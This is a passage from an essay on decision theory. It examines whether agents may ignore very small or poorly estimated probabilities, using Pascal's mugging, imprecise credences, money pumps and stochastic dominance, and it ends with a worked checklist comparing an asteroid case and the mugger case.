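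But a tolerance needs a reason, as Clatterbuck points out. The builder can ignore 2 mm because the fixings hold equally well at either width. With a gamble, the error an agent can tolerate depends on the prize. If Pascal doesn't mind losing up to one day of expected value, and the prize is 10¹⁸ days, he can ignore probabilities below 10⁻¹⁸. His own estimate is a hundred times higher than this cut-off, and the cut-off falls tenfold each time the mugger multiplies the promise by ten. Smith's principle is compatible with this result because it allows a different cut-off for each gamble, but then it doesn't let Pascal ignore the mugger's offer.

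Clatterbuck's main argument is that an agent may treat probabilities as equal when the evidence lacks the resolution to separate them. Someone who measures a board many times with rulers marked only in centimetres may learn that it is between 10 and 11 cm wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Similarly, a forecaster may be able to tell a 10 percent chance of rain from a 30 percent chance, but not 11 percent from 12. On this view, the agent may round 0.50001 to 0.5 and, for the same reason, 0.00001 to zero.

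This defence could hold however much computation is available, because more computation doesn't make the evidence more precise. But rounding 0.50001 to 0.5 changes an expected value by 0.002 percent, while rounding 0.00001 to zero removes all of it. On a base-10 log-odds scale, the first change is less than 0.00002 units and the second is infinite. Evidence that can't distinguish one in a billion from zero usually can't distinguish it from two in a billion either, so the agent needs some further reason to round down rather than up.

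### A range in place of an average

The further reason may come from imprecise credences, in which an agent has a set of probabilities instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise credences among four major challenges to the standard theory of rational choice.

Clatterbuck's example of an unfamiliar casino helps show how they differ from averaging. On a fair American roulette wheel, red comes up 18 times in 38, or 47.4 percent. A gambler suspects the casino has rigged the wheel so that red never comes up. If he has good reason to think there is a 50 percent chance the wheel is fair, his probability for red is half of 47.4 percent, or 23.7 percent.

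But perhaps he knows nothing about casinos in this country, and his evidence supports 50 percent no better than 5 or 95. His probability for red then ranges from 0 to 47.4 percent. A bet that costs $1 and returns $3 on red loses $1 at the bottom of the range and gains an average of 42 cents at the top.

This answers the claim that expected value already averages over evidential uncertainty. The claim holds if the evidence supports particular weights for the average. If it doesn't, even an agent who has thought about everything has a range of expected values rather than one.

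Such an agent needs a different decision rule. *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) discusses one for cases of deep uncertainty, called the maximality rule. This rule permits any option unless some alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the set. The gambler may therefore accept or decline the bet.

The rule can also permit Pascal to keep his wallet. In one sequel, he gives a range of probabilities from 10⁻¹⁶ down to almost zero. The offer of 10¹⁸ days breaks even at a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, which is inside that range, so he may either refuse or pay.

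Whether Pascal may refuse depends on where his range lies relative to the break-even point, not on how wide it is. If the range ran from 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻¹⁵, his estimate could be off by a factor of 100, but the offer would be worth between 10 and 1,000 days and he would have to accept it. If it ran from 0.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸, he could refuse, even though his estimate could be off by only a factor of two. Premise 3 is therefore false as a general rule, because a large error doesn't permit an agent to ignore a possibility unless the range also extends below the break-even point.

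The mugger can also lower the break-even point by promising more. If the bottom of Pascal's range is above zero and stays fixed, a large enough promise lowers the break-even point below the whole range. Pascal can rule this out only if his range extends to zero, or if it falls as the promise grows, as it would with a leverage penalty.

Clatterbuck suggests that zero will often be in the range, because some of the models an agent considers are deterministic and give many events no chance. She also recognizes that this may permit too much, since an agent who always considers such a model could always round down. Moreover, considering a model in which the mugger has no chance of being honest doesn't by itself make Pascal's credence zero. Pascal would have to be certain that the model is right, and it would be strange to base that certainty on poor evidence.

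### Whether anyone can act on a range

Clatterbuck reports an objection from the philosophers Adam Elga and Cian Dorr that any rule for making decisions has to use some estimate from the range, so in practice the agent has a precise credence. If the rule uses the midpoint, for example, Pascal's credence is in practice 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The offer is then worth about 50 days, and he should pay.

The maximality rule doesn't pick an estimate, but it can lead an agent to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone offers the gambler the $1 bet that returns $3 on red, and afterwards a $1.90 bet that returns $3 on anything else. Together they cost $2.90 and always return $3. The first is worth taking if the probability of red is above 33.3 percent, and the second if it is below 36.7 percent. Both figures are inside the gambler's range, so he may refuse each bet when it is offered and miss the 10 cents.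 Anyone with a single probability for red would accept at least one of the bets.

A defender could reply that the gambler should judge the bets as a package. Taking both is better than taking neither at every probability in the range, so the maximality rule would forbid refusing both. But whether he may refuse the second bet would then depend on whether he refused the first, even though that earlier choice has nothing to do with the wheel.

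The philosopher Sarah Moss defends another approach, which Clatterbuck adopts. An agent who acts has to identify with one probability in the range, but may choose it for practical reasons and choose a different one on another occasion. Physicists do something similar when they assume a frictionless surface for one calculation and include friction in the next. On this approach, an agent can treat a probability as zero without believing that it is zero, but needs a practical reason to choose zero over the other values in the range.

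### A billion missiles

The philosopher Richard Chappell uses a case like this one to object to rounding very small probabilities down to zero. Suppose a killer asteroid is heading for the Earth, and people could build a billion missiles, each with an independent one in a billion chance of knocking it off course. If they fire them all, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will succeed. But if everyone ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million, nobody will build a missile.

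The probabilities in this version are known. Clatterbuck makes the case harder by supposing that the evidence shows only that a missile's chance of success is between 0 and 1 in 900 million, a range that includes the original one in a billion. Suppose that the asteroid would kill 8 billion people, and that building a missile uses resources that would otherwise save one life. Building it then saves more lives in expectation if its chance of success is above 1 in 8 billion, which is true of almost 90 percent of the range but not of the bottom.

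Clatterbuck thinks cases like this cast the most doubt on rounding down, and resolves them by comparing the two possible mistakes. If a missile's chance of success is really one in a billion, building it saves eight lives on average. Someone who treats the chance as zero would use the resources to save one life instead, for a net loss of seven. If the chance is really zero, someone who builds the missile loses the one life those resources could have saved. Because the first mistake is worse, the agent should act on a figure towards the top of the range. More computation might narrow the range, but it would not make the two mistakes equally bad.

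This advice is sensible for the asteroid, but it also favors paying the mugger. Refusing loses Pascal an expected 99 days if the right probability is 10⁻¹⁶, while paying loses him one day if it is zero. If he compares only these two mistakes, he should pay, and a larger promise strengthens the case.

### Possibilities on both sides

Clatterbuck's answer is that the stakes are usually not so one-sided. Besides the one in a billion chance of success, there might be a 1 in 5 billion chance that a terrorist steals the missile and uses it to cause an impact. There might also be a 1 in 2 billion chance that humanity's future will be full of suffering, so that stopping the asteroid does more harm than good. If all three outcomes are equally large, the missile's net effect is

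(1 − 0.2 − 0.5) × 10⁻⁹ × 8 billion = 2.4 lives saved.

If the last probability is twice as high, the net effect is −1.6 lives, so an error of a factor of two, which is small for guesses like these, changes the decision. Mistakes are now equally serious in either direction, and Clatterbuck thinks it is more acceptable to ignore all such possibilities.

Anyone who names one unlikely claim with enormous stakes can almost always name another, which Reflective Altruism calls the naming game. The best-known example is the many gods objection to Pascal's wager. For any god who rewards belief, there could be another who punishes it.

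Yudkowsky's objection, mentioned in the discussion of complexity penalties, is that opposed possibilities will not cancel exactly, and even a small imbalance can matter. If the possibilities for and against paying the mugger each have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ and stakes of 10¹⁸ days, a 1 percent difference between them is worth one day, the same as the wallet. If the stakes on both sides are a thousand times larger, a 0.001 percent difference is enough.

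The strength of this objection depends on why the agent expects the possibilities to cancel. When the evidence on both sides is exactly alike, as with the dropped pencil that might destroy the world, the two possibilities cancel exactly, and the agent hasn't ignored anything.

More often, each side has different considerations in its favour, and the agent can't tell which are stronger. Yudkowsky is right that the agent can't then assume the difference is zero, but the agent can't assume it favours the mugger either. If the evidence narrows the difference only to somewhere between, say, −50 and +50 days, the maximality rule permits either choice.

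Yudkowsky's argument implies that the mugger's promise is slight evidence of honesty on every estimate in Pascal's range. If so, the chance that the mugger will do the opposite of what he says is too small to balance the chance that he is honest. To be permitted to ignore the promise, Pascal then needs other possibilities that count against paying, such as the chance that he could do enormous good by keeping his wallet. More computation may help him compare all these possibilities, and if together they clearly favour paying, he is no longer permitted to ignore the promise.

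Clatterbuck warns that counting only the most striking remote possibility distorts the expected value, so an agent who ignores the opposed possibilities must also ignore the striking one. Pascal, for example, may ignore both the mugger's magic and the possibilities opposed to it, but he can't count only the magic.

### Where to put the threshold

Any fixed threshold seems arbitrary. Monton derives one from the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ if that takes n tosses. Each possible number of tosses adds one dollar to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Monton would pay $50 to play, which implies ignoring sequences with a probability below roughly one in 2 quadrillion. Pascal's probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is lower than that, so by this standard he could ignore the mugger. But someone who would pay only $30 has a threshold of about one in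 a billion, a million times higher, and it is hard to see why the amount someone would pay to play a coin game should determine which probabilities they can ignore.

Clatterbuck replies that the threshold can be based on evidence, because rounding down starts where the evidence is too poor to distinguish between probabilities. She concedes that some arbitrariness remains, since someone still has to decide how poor the evidence must be. The maximality rule needs no threshold, because the agent only has to know whether the range includes the break-even point.

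A threshold can also give different answers depending on how the agent divides up the outcomes. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith (2024) imagines a householder who wants to drill into a wall in a district where 1 house in 10,000 has asbestos in its walls. Half of those houses have blue asbestos and half brown. If the threshold is 1 in 15,000, the householder cannot ignore asbestos. But blue and brown asbestos each have a probability of 1 in 20,000, so a householder who lists them separately may ignore both.

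The same problem arises with repeated risks, as the forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* illustrates with seatbelts. Driving 500 miles carries about a 1 in a million risk of death, so the risk for a single mile is about 1 in 500 million. Someone who ignored the risk of each mile would never wear a seatbelt, although the lifetime risk of dying in a crash is about 1 in 100. The post recommends adding up the risks and choosing one policy for all of them.

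Adding up the chances also solves the original missile problem, because the missiles are independent. It doesn't help the mugger's case, because he either has magical powers or he doesn't, so the chances of the people who pay him are not independent. Clatterbuck quotes the philosopher Petra Kosonen, who points out that if a googolplex people all paid him, the chance that any of them got the reward would still be small.

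Another objection concerns choices between two options whose chances of success are both below the threshold. Suppose someone can have one of two free missile launchers, one with a 1 in 2 billion chance of success and the other with a 1 in 1 billion chance. An agent who treats both chances as zero has no reason to prefer the better launcher. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, suggests using ordinary expected value to break such ties. But Clatterbuck asks why an agent who still knows the probabilities and uses them to choose a launcher shouldn't also use them to decide whether a launcher is worth buying.

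Moss's approach gives a partial answer. The evidence may show that one launcher is twice as likely to succeed as the other without showing how likely either is. The agent can then use the comparison to choose between them, but still has no definite probability of success to weigh against the price.

### Money pumps

Treating small probabilities as zero can also cost an agent money. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, examines money pumps, which are sequences of choices that each look reasonable to the agent but together guarantee a loss. Kosonen considers one kind especially hard to answer, in which a coin toss moves a probability across the threshold below which the agent ignores it.

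For example, suppose an agent ignores every probability below one in a million. She owns a ticket that becomes valid only if a fair coin lands heads. If valid, the ticket has a 1 in 600,000 chance of winning $10 million.

1. Before the toss, her chance of winning is 1 in 1.2 million, so she treats the ticket as worthless. A dealer offers to replace it with a promise of $5 if the coin lands heads, for a fee of one cent. She accepts.
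2. If the coin lands heads, the ticket's chance of winning is 1 in 600,000, which is above her threshold. The ticket is now worth $16.67 on average, so she gives the dealer her $5 and another cent to get it back.

After heads, she has her original ticket but is two cents poorer. After tails, she has nothing, as she would have had anyway, and is one cent poorer. She could avoid this by foreseeing the second trade and refusing the first, or by making a plan and sticking to it. Kosonen considers several such policies but still concludes that this money pump is a difficult challenge for anyone who discounts small probabilities.

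Estimation error is a less vulnerable reason for ignoring small probabilities. The agent in the example knows her exact chance of winning, so estimation error gives her no reason to ignore it at either stage. If nobody could estimate the ticket's chance of winning, the coin toss would not improve the evidence, so she could consistently ignore the ticket before and after the toss. She would be vulnerable only if she acted on different probabilities in her range at different times, as Moss allows, without keeping to a plan.

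### Background uncertainty

An agent can also have reason to take a long shot without maximising expected value. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) relies on stochastic dominance, a much less controversial principle. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. For example, the launcher with a 1 in 1 billion chance dominates the one with a 1 in 2 billion chance.

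A long shot cannot dominate a sure gain when the two are compared in isolation, because the long shot might yield less. But Tarsney shows that it can if the agent cares about the total value in the world, most of which is uncertain and does not depend on the choice.

Suppose one option certainly saves one life, and the other has a probability p of saving an astronomical number. Saving one life raises total value to any given level only if the rest of the world falls short of that level by less than one life. The long shot does so with probability p if the rest of the world falls short at all. Suppose also that when the rest of the world falls short of a level, the chance that it does so by less than one life is at most about one in a billion. (This is true if the value of the rest of the world follows a double-exponential distribution with a scale of a billion lives.) The long shot then dominates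 if p is above about one in a billion. An agent who ignored a 1 in 100 million chance would therefore choose the worse option by a standard that hardly anyone rejects.

In this example, the long shot does not dominate if its probability is below one in a billion, however large its prize. Tarsney concludes more generally that stochastic dominance does not require agents to take options that are better only because of sufficiently small probabilities of extreme payoffs.

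Dominance doesn't force Pascal to pay the mugger. A billion lives of about 30,000 days each come to 3 × 10¹³ days. If Pascal is unsure of the world's total by that much and his wallet is worth one day, the cut-off is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. His credence of 10⁻¹⁶ is about 300 times lower. Dominance does, however, count against ignoring many of the long shots that governments and charities consider.

### Ignoring the outlandish

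Kaczmarek and Martin Smith both defend ignoring some remote possibilities for reasons other than their low probability. Smith would drive to a pharmacy to cure a friend's headache, despite a tiny risk of killing someone on the way. But he would not get the painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery that kills whoever draws the marked ticket, even if the lottery had so many tickets that the risk of death was lower than on the drive. A fatal crash would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes, but drawing the marked ticket would not, because every ticket is equally likely to be drawn.

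Smith calls outcomes that need such an explanation abnormal, and proposes that agents may ignore an outcome if it is abnormal enough. This rule handles the asbestos case better, because the possibility that one of two outcomes will happen is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. A householder therefore can't justify ignoring a serious risk by dividing it into smaller ones.

The rule has a problem of its own, which Smith leaves open. Suppose twenty supports hold up a damaged roof, which will fall if any one of them fails. Engineers have tested each support, so any failure would be abnormal, and the roof's collapse would be no more abnormal than a single failure. But if each support has a 2 percent chance of failing, the roof has a 33 percent chance of falling. That risk is too high for anyone to move in just because a collapse would need explaining.

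Kaczmarek uses models of the world instead of explanations. He first considers ignoring outcomes that are far, on average, from what the agent's rival models describe. In one of his examples, this would let an agent ignore two outcomes whose models each have a credence of 49 percent and bet everything on a third, whose model has a credence of 2 percent. He therefore settles on a stricter test, under which an outcome is outlandish only if the agent scarcely believes any model in which it happens, and those models together have a tiny share of the agent's credence.

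Kaczmarek thinks his rule and Smith's give different results for the warlord's offer. On his reading, Smith's rule would let an agent ignore the chance of snow in Los Angeles, but Kaczmarek's would not. Both rules let an agent ignore the chance that a stranger has magical powers.

Neither rule depends on the cost of computation or on estimation error. Smith writes that ignoring a remote possibility can be rational "even when this brings no gains in decision making efficiency". Pascal could know that exactly one mugger in 10 quadrillion is a magician, and Smith's rule might still let him ignore the possibility. Anyone who finds these rules convincing has a reason to keep the wallet, but not one based on estimation error.

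### A checklist and two cases

An agent who wants to ignore a possibility because its probability is so uncertain can go through four steps:

1. Calculate the break-even probability, which is the cost of acting divided by the gain if the possibility is real. Treat similar, independent choices as a group.
2. Find the range of probabilities that the evidence allows. If the whole range is above the break-even point, act. If it is all below, don't.
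3. If the break-even point is inside the range, find out whether more computation or new data could settle the matter in time and at a reasonable price.
4. If not, compare the possible mistakes. If the stakes are one-sided, use a figure near the top of the range. If there are many opposed possibilities and the evidence doesn't show which side is stronger, it is permissible to ignore them all.

The first case is an unlikely event that can be modelled well. An asteroid would kill a billion people if it hit the Earth, and deflecting it would use resources that could otherwise save 100 lives, so the break-even probability is 1 in 10 million. Astronomers simulate a million orbits that fit their measurements, and none hits the Earth. By the 3/n rule, the probability could still be as high as 3 in a million. Then computation becomes a thousand times cheaper, and they simulate a billion orbits for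 the same price. Suppose 500 of these hit. The estimated probability is then 1 in 2 million, with a typical error of about 4.5 percent.

In the second case, Pascal has ten seconds to think about the mugger's promise, and his probability range runs from 10⁻¹⁶ down to almost nothing. A thousand times more computation gives him the equivalent of nearly three hours. Suppose he uses it to work out what the promise would involve, and this lowers the top of his range to 10⁻¹⁷.

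| | Asteroid, before | Asteroid, after | Mugger, before | Mugger, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break-even probability | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Range | 0 to 3 in a million | Close to 1 in 2 million | Almost 0 to 10⁻¹⁶ | Almost 0 to 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Could more computation settle it? | Yes | Already settled | Possibly | Probably not |
| Stakes | One-sided | One-sided | Opposed possibilities | Opposed possibilities |
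| Decision | Keep simulating, or deflect if time runs out | Deflect | May refuse if there is no time to think | May refuse |

The deflection now saves 500 lives on average at the expense of 100. If only 20 of the billion orbits had hit the Earth, the astronomers would have been right to leave the asteroid alone, because deflecting it would have saved only 20 lives on average, not because the probability was too uncertain to use.

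Pascal may refuse both before and after three hours of thought, but only if the evidence doesn't show whether the opposed possibilities favour paying. Without those possibilities the stakes would be one-sided, and even after the three hours he would risk losing nine days by refusing and only one by paying. If the mugger raises the promise to 10³⁰ days, the break-even probability falls to 10⁻³⁰. Pascal may then refuse only if his range of probabilities extends that low and the opposed possibilities have grown along with the promise. Both conditions depend on his prior and evidence, and a noisier estimate would satisfy neither.
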